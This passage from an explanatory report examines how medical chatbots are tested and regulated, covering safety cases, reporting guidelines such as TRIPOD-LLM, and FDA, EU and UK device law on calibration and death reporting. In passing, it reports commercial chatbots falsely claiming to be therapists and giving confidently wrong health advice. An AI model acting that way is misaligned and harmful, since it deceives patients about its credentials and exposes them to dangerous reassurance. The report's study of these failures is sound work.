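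A change that seems likely to reduce errors can greatly increase them. Asgari and colleagues had the model list the facts from a consultation before writing the note. Compared with an earlier prompt, serious invented statements in 25 notes rose from 4 to 25, and serious omissions rose from 24 to 47. They caught this in testing, before any clinician used the new version.

Repeating the whole assessment after every small change would be impractical. The developer could instead rerun the asthma chatbot on all its recorded cases, including the private ones, after any change, and repeat the silent run after a change of model. The results should cover both accuracy and calibration, since an update can make the chatbot right more often but also more confident in its remaining mistakes. The developer must also keep the tested version fixed until its replacement has passed. Outsiders often cannot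 tell which version the evidence applies to. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that only 27% of 131 studies of products that analyse eye images reported the model version.

### Safety cases and reporting guidelines

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. For the asthma chatbot, the main claim might be that adults with asthma are at no greater risk with it than with the nurse line. A claim about each hazard would support the main one, such as "the chatbot asks about the inhaler before it reassures anyone". Each of these claims would come with the test results that support it and any remaining doubts.

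England's National Health Service already uses this approach for health software. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, DCB0129 requires manufacturers to manage clinical risks and appoint a clinical safety officer, and DCB0160 sets requirements for the organisations that use the software. The main documents are a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. Separate standards suit language models because a hospital may connect a tested model to untested records or give it to staff the manufacturer did not anticipate.

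A safety case can still be wrong. The company that wants to sell the product often writes it, and it will contain no evidence that an unlisted hazard is under control. An independent reviewer should therefore look for missing hazards as well as check the listed ones. The case should also state which results would disprove it, such as finding that 4% of the Spanish speakers whom the product told to wait had an emergency.

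Reviewers can judge the evidence only if the studies describe what they did. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) contains a checklist of 19 main items. Researchers who follow it report the model's version, the prompts, the intended users, the level of human oversight and how the system should handle poor or missing input. For some tasks, the checklist also covers how researchers determined probabilities and chose thresholds, but it does not mention calibration by name, so an assessor would have to request calibration results separately.

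Vasey and colleagues' DECIDE-AI guideline covers small live studies, in which an AI system's advice affects real patients. Its 27 items include errors and harms, changes made to the system during the study, and how often users agreed with its recommendations. The experts who wrote the guideline left out users' trust because they knew of no accepted way to measure it. This is an important gap when assessing a chatbot that may sound too sure.

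Neither guideline sets a standard of safety, so a study could follow every item and still report that its chatbot missed half of all asthma attacks. Many studies do not follow every item. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* checked studies of kidney medicine against TRIPOD-LLM and found that they often left out details of the prompts and the data, so nobody could repeat the tests exactly.

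### Proof before release or release under monitoring

People disagree mainly about how much of this evidence a developer needs before the public can use a system. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that, before consumer health tools are widely released, tests by outsiders should at least show that they are safe in emergencies. They suggest that evaluating these tools in a similar way to medical devices may be justified. Associate Professor McCradden, who leads a project on silent trials, told the magazine mivision that such trials should eventually be mandatory for adopting AI tools in medicine.

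The argument for earlier release is that existing care also harms people. Patients wait weeks for appointments, and nurses and doctors miss emergencies. Delaying release may not keep people from untested advice, because many already ask general chatbots about their symptoms. A specialised asthma chatbot that has passed some tests could be safer than these.

The argument for early release depends on comparing the chatbot with the care patients would get without it. An asthma patient who would otherwise call a nurse gains nothing from a chatbot that is only better than no advice. The argument also depends on how quickly monitoring would reveal harm. Suppose full proof takes a year, and the chatbot would either prevent 160 deaths in that year or cause 160. If monitoring would expose a harmful chatbot after three months, early release risks 40 deaths, and it saves lives on average if the chatbot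 has more than a 20% chance of being beneficial. If monitoring would reveal nothing all year, that chance has to be above 50%.

Complete proof before release is impossible, since no developer can collect three million checked conversations in advance. But tests on recorded emergencies and a silent run put no patient at risk from the chatbot's advice, and they could have exposed the asthma failures that Ramaswamy and colleagues found in a product already open to the public. There seems to be no good reason to skip them. After these tests, a hospital that can follow its patients and withdraw a tool within days has a reasonable case for starting early with a small group. The case is much weaker for a company that never learns what happened to the people its chatbot told to wait, because its monitoring could miss the deaths.

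## What regulators require

As of December 2026, medical device law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom does not require a language model's confidence to match its accuracy. Regulators first ask whether a product is a medical device, which depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. The maker of a medical device has to show that it is safe and report deaths that it may have caused. Most of these duties do not apply to other products, even if many people ask them about symptoms such as chest pain.

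### When US law treats software as a device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress has excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including programs for hospital administration, patient records and healthy living unrelated to disease. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices fall in the middle class, and their makers usually must show before sale that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

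A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in 2026 that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, lists one exception, a product from UpDoc that the agency cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational front end to a fixed protocol, which may be why officials do not count it as generative AI.

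### What the FDA leaves outside review

Software for clinicians is exempt if it meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without directing it, and let that professional check the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. A literature tool such as OpenEvidence could plausibly meet these conditions because it shows doctors its references.

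Software that advises patients or caregivers cannot qualify for this exemption. Software for urgent decisions cannot qualify either, because a doctor would not have time to check its advice. The guidance says that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly, so it treats sepsis and stroke alerts as devices.

The FDA relaxed its policy on risk scores in January 2026, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. Its 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a risk score for a specific disease. Under the new guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements for some of these programs, such as software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from their weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The same software remains under FDA oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

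Doctors compare such a score with a treatment threshold, so its calibration matters a great deal. If the software gives a 5% risk when the true figure is 12%, a patient may not get a drug that would have helped, and the FDA will not have checked the figure beforehand. The guidance recommends giving doctors the results of validation studies and any "knowns/unknowns", such as missing data. These could include uncertainty, but the guidance does not mention calibration. Gonzalez and Newberger question whether the agency put innovation ahead of patient safety, and note that it made these changes without asking for public comment.

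The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. The agency does not intend to check whether these products comply with device rules, including the rule on reporting deaths and injuries. The policy does not cover a product that refers to specific diseases, guides treatment or prompts particular clinical action. A chatbot that coaches people on sleep could qualify, but one that tells someone with asthma whether to go to the emergency department probably could not.

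A wellness product may suggest that seeing a professional could help, but it may not name a disease or call a reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, who will get the suggestion without the reason. The restriction also makes it hard to tell users how worried they should be, which is the purpose of a calibrated warning.

The FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software the day after it issued the wellness guidance, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

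### "Not intended for diagnosis or treatment"

OpenAI's disclaimer that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" helps the company but does not settle the product's legal status. *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021), a federal regulation, allows the FDA to infer intent from a company's statements, a product's design or how the company distributes it. The FDA can also consider the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises. OpenAI has such knowledge, since it has published figures on how many people bring health questions to ChatGPT.

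Advertising can also outweigh a disclaimer. AGG's *AI Claims — Yay or Oy?* describes an August 2025 FDA warning letter to a company whose marketing suggested that its software could predict falls or cognitive decline. The FDA considered these claims diagnostic even though they did not explicitly mention diagnosis.

Lawyers disagree about whether chatbots are medical devices. *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), by two student authors at Harvard's Petrie-Flom health law centre, argues that ChatGPT Health already is one. In their view, a chatbot without guardrails to stop people seeking a diagnosis has that use built into its design. The law firm Mintz (2023) took the opposite view of chatbots that nobody promotes for medical advice, seeing "no discernable intent to market the chatbot for a medical purpose".

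Mintz's argument predates ChatGPT Health by almost three years, and it fits a general chatbot better than a product with "Health" in its name that reads medical records. The Harvard argument has a weakness too, because search engine companies also know that people look up their symptoms and do not stop them. The FDA would therefore probably have a stronger case against ChatGPT Health than against ordinary ChatGPT. But the distinction between them has become less clear since July, when OpenAI began letting ChatGPT use connected medical records in any conversation.

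In practice, commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's oversight, according to MedTech Dive. OpenAI therefore does not have to report cases such as those of Wan and Winters to the agency, whereas a device maker would.

### What the FDA is considering for generative AI

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee devoted its first meeting, in November 2024, to generative AI. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (FDA, 2024), the minutes of that meeting, lists testing before sale, risk management and monitoring after sale among the topics. At a meeting a year later, experts raised concerns about people turning to unregulated chatbots for mental health support. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

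In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is neither guidance nor a proposed change of policy. The paper would rate a product's risk by how strongly the product directs someone to act and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer could be. According to Innolitics, advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain rates as high risk even though it is only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such advice less directive. A product for patients may also rate higher than one for doctors, because patients cannot check the answer.

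The paper also mentions calibration. Innolitics lists ten areas that a company might have to test, including "Calibration, uncertainty, clinical deferral". False confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. Other tests would cover excessive reassurance, long conversations, and sending too few or too many people for urgent care. If the FDA adopts these ideas, a company could no longer rely on accuracy alone.

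It is far from certain that the FDA will adopt these proposals. Covington's legal alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's discussion paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require. The discussion paper also does not settle which functions count as devices, so consumer chatbots could remain outside the rules even if every proposal became policy. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away. For earlier kinds of AI, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years after that.

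The paper would make the company selling the finished device responsible for testing it, even if another company developed the underlying model. Model developers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about their models, which device makers could cite with permission. Since developers publish little about calibration, many device makers would have to measure it themselves. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want tech companies to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

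### The European Union

Intended purpose also matters in EU law, but it depends more on what the maker says about the product. The Medical Device Regulation defines it by the product's label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. The definition does not include the maker's knowledge that people use a chatbot for diagnosis, so a disclaimer that matches the company's advertising probably protects the company more in the EU than in the United States.

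Software that counts as a device and informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally needs an assessment by an independent body. It belongs in the highest risk class if a decision based on it could cause death or irreversible harm. The regulation requires diagnostic devices to be accurate enough for their purpose, and it requires makers to state the limits of that accuracy. In the regulation, "calibration" refers to adjusting instruments, not to matching confidence to accuracy.

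The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks throughout a system's life, state its accuracy and how they measured it, and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act specifically requires that overseers be able to guard against automation bias. It does not explicitly require calibration, but it arguably implies such a duty, because a provider could hardly manage the risk of confident wrong answers without measuring how often they occur.

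These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to The National Law Review. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses that includes the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to medical devices that need an independent assessment. A hospital triage tool could therefore face the earlier date even if it is a medical device. It is less clear whether a symptom checker that people use at home counts as emergency triage. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices out of the direct scope of these duties and handling AI requirements through device law.

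### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces medical device law in the UK, where whether a product counts as a device also depends on its intended purpose. In 2023, the MHRA wrote that a language model developed or adapted for medical purposes was likely to be a device, but that a general model without medical claims probably was not. Device law requires makers to show that a product performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. This implies some attention to overconfidence, but the law does not explicitly require makers to measure calibration.

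The NHS safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 apply to health software used in England's health service, whether or not it is a medical device. A manufacturer or hospital that lists "confident wrong advice" as a hazard has to assess and control it, but neither standard requires a calibration test. The standards also do not cover a chatbot that someone uses at home without NHS involvement.

### State laws and the Federal Trade Commission

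The Petrie-Flom Center counts more than 200 AI laws passed across 48 US states, mostly narrow ones on transparency, consumer protection and child safety. A December 2025 executive order authorised the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so some of these may not last.

Several state laws deal directly with AI health advice. California requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their condition, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it. The state also prohibits AI products from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice. Illinois bans AI from providing therapy on its own. These laws may make people more careful about whom they trust, but they don't require a chatbot to convey how likely its answer is to be wrong.

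The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whether or not a product is a medical device. If a company advertised its chatbot as reliable for health questions when its own tests showed that it often gave wrong answers confidently, the FTC could treat the advertising as deceptive. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents. The FTC does not approve chatbots before release or set a standard for their medical accuracy.

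### Who must report a death

In the United States, a device maker that learns its product may have caused or contributed to a death has 30 days to tell the FDA. Hospitals and nursing homes have ten working days. In the EU, device makers must report a death to national authorities within ten days. UK law requires device makers to report serious incidents, including deaths, to the MHRA. All of these duties depend on someone connecting the death with the software.

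The EU has the closest equivalent for general chatbots. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths that an AI system directly or indirectly led to, to the European Commission's AI Office. In principle, this could cover a death that followed a chatbot's medical advice. California also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but its definition covers events such as catastrophes, stolen models and loss of control, and would not normally include a single death after a wrong answer about a dose.

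| Regime | Consumer chatbot with a disclaimer | Calibration or uncertainty | Who must report a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Outside in practice | Not required; named only in a discussion paper | Device makers, hospitals and nursing homes |
| US wellness policy | Outside if it discusses specific diseases | Absent | Nobody in practice, as the FDA does not enforce the duty |
| EU device law | Probably outside | Implied by the rules on accuracy | Device makers |
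| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Outside unless it is a device or has a listed use | Implied, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Device makers under device law; other providers under the Act |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general models | Covered if it runs on such a model | Not required by name | Model developers |
| UK device law | Probably outside | Implied by the rules on safety and performance | Device makers |
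| NHS safety standards | Outside unless the NHS uses it | Implied if it is a listed hazard | No separate duty to tell a regulator |
| US state laws | Covered by some disclosure rules | Absent | Generally nobody, for a wrong medical answer |
| FTC | Covered | Relevant only if the company misleads users | Nobody |

### The dispute over premarket review

Supporters of FDA review for consumer health chatbots argue that a product that does a doctor's work should have to be proven before people use it. "If OpenAI wants to play doctor, it has to play by the rules," says a Petrie-Flom Center article, which stresses that people who cannot easily afford a doctor have a financial reason to believe a reassuring answer. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic illnesses, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market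 them for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health.

Opponents of heavy premarket requirements object to the cost and delay, though they mostly discuss AI medical devices in general. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly designed framework risks "delaying patient access to beneficial tools, chilling investment". The Chamber accepts the idea of rating products by how independently they operate and the consequences of their errors. Innolitics argues that a study before release captures only one version of a model and that "Premarket evidence can bankrupt companies before they get to market". It would prefer that companies continuously monitor their products after release, which it could help them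 do.

Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. Others think the agency already has enough power, according to the Congressional Research Service. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the discussion paper drew hundreds of comments from patients, providers and companies.

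The FDA is asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, a device regulation specialist, notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. A pilot programme, TEMPO, already allows some companies to collect real-world data without premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to offer cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

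Companies update their models often, so a premarket study describes only the version tested. This is a better reason to repeat testing than to skip it. In the United States, consumer chatbots currently undergo no premarket review, and the companies that make them have no duty to report deaths linked to the chatbots' medical advice.

Device law requires adverse event reporting for every class of device, but many low-risk devices need no review before sale. If the FDA decided that health chatbots were devices, it could therefore choose not to enforce premarket review but still require companies to report deaths. These reports would not yield a death rate, but they could reveal cases that now become public mainly through lawsuits.
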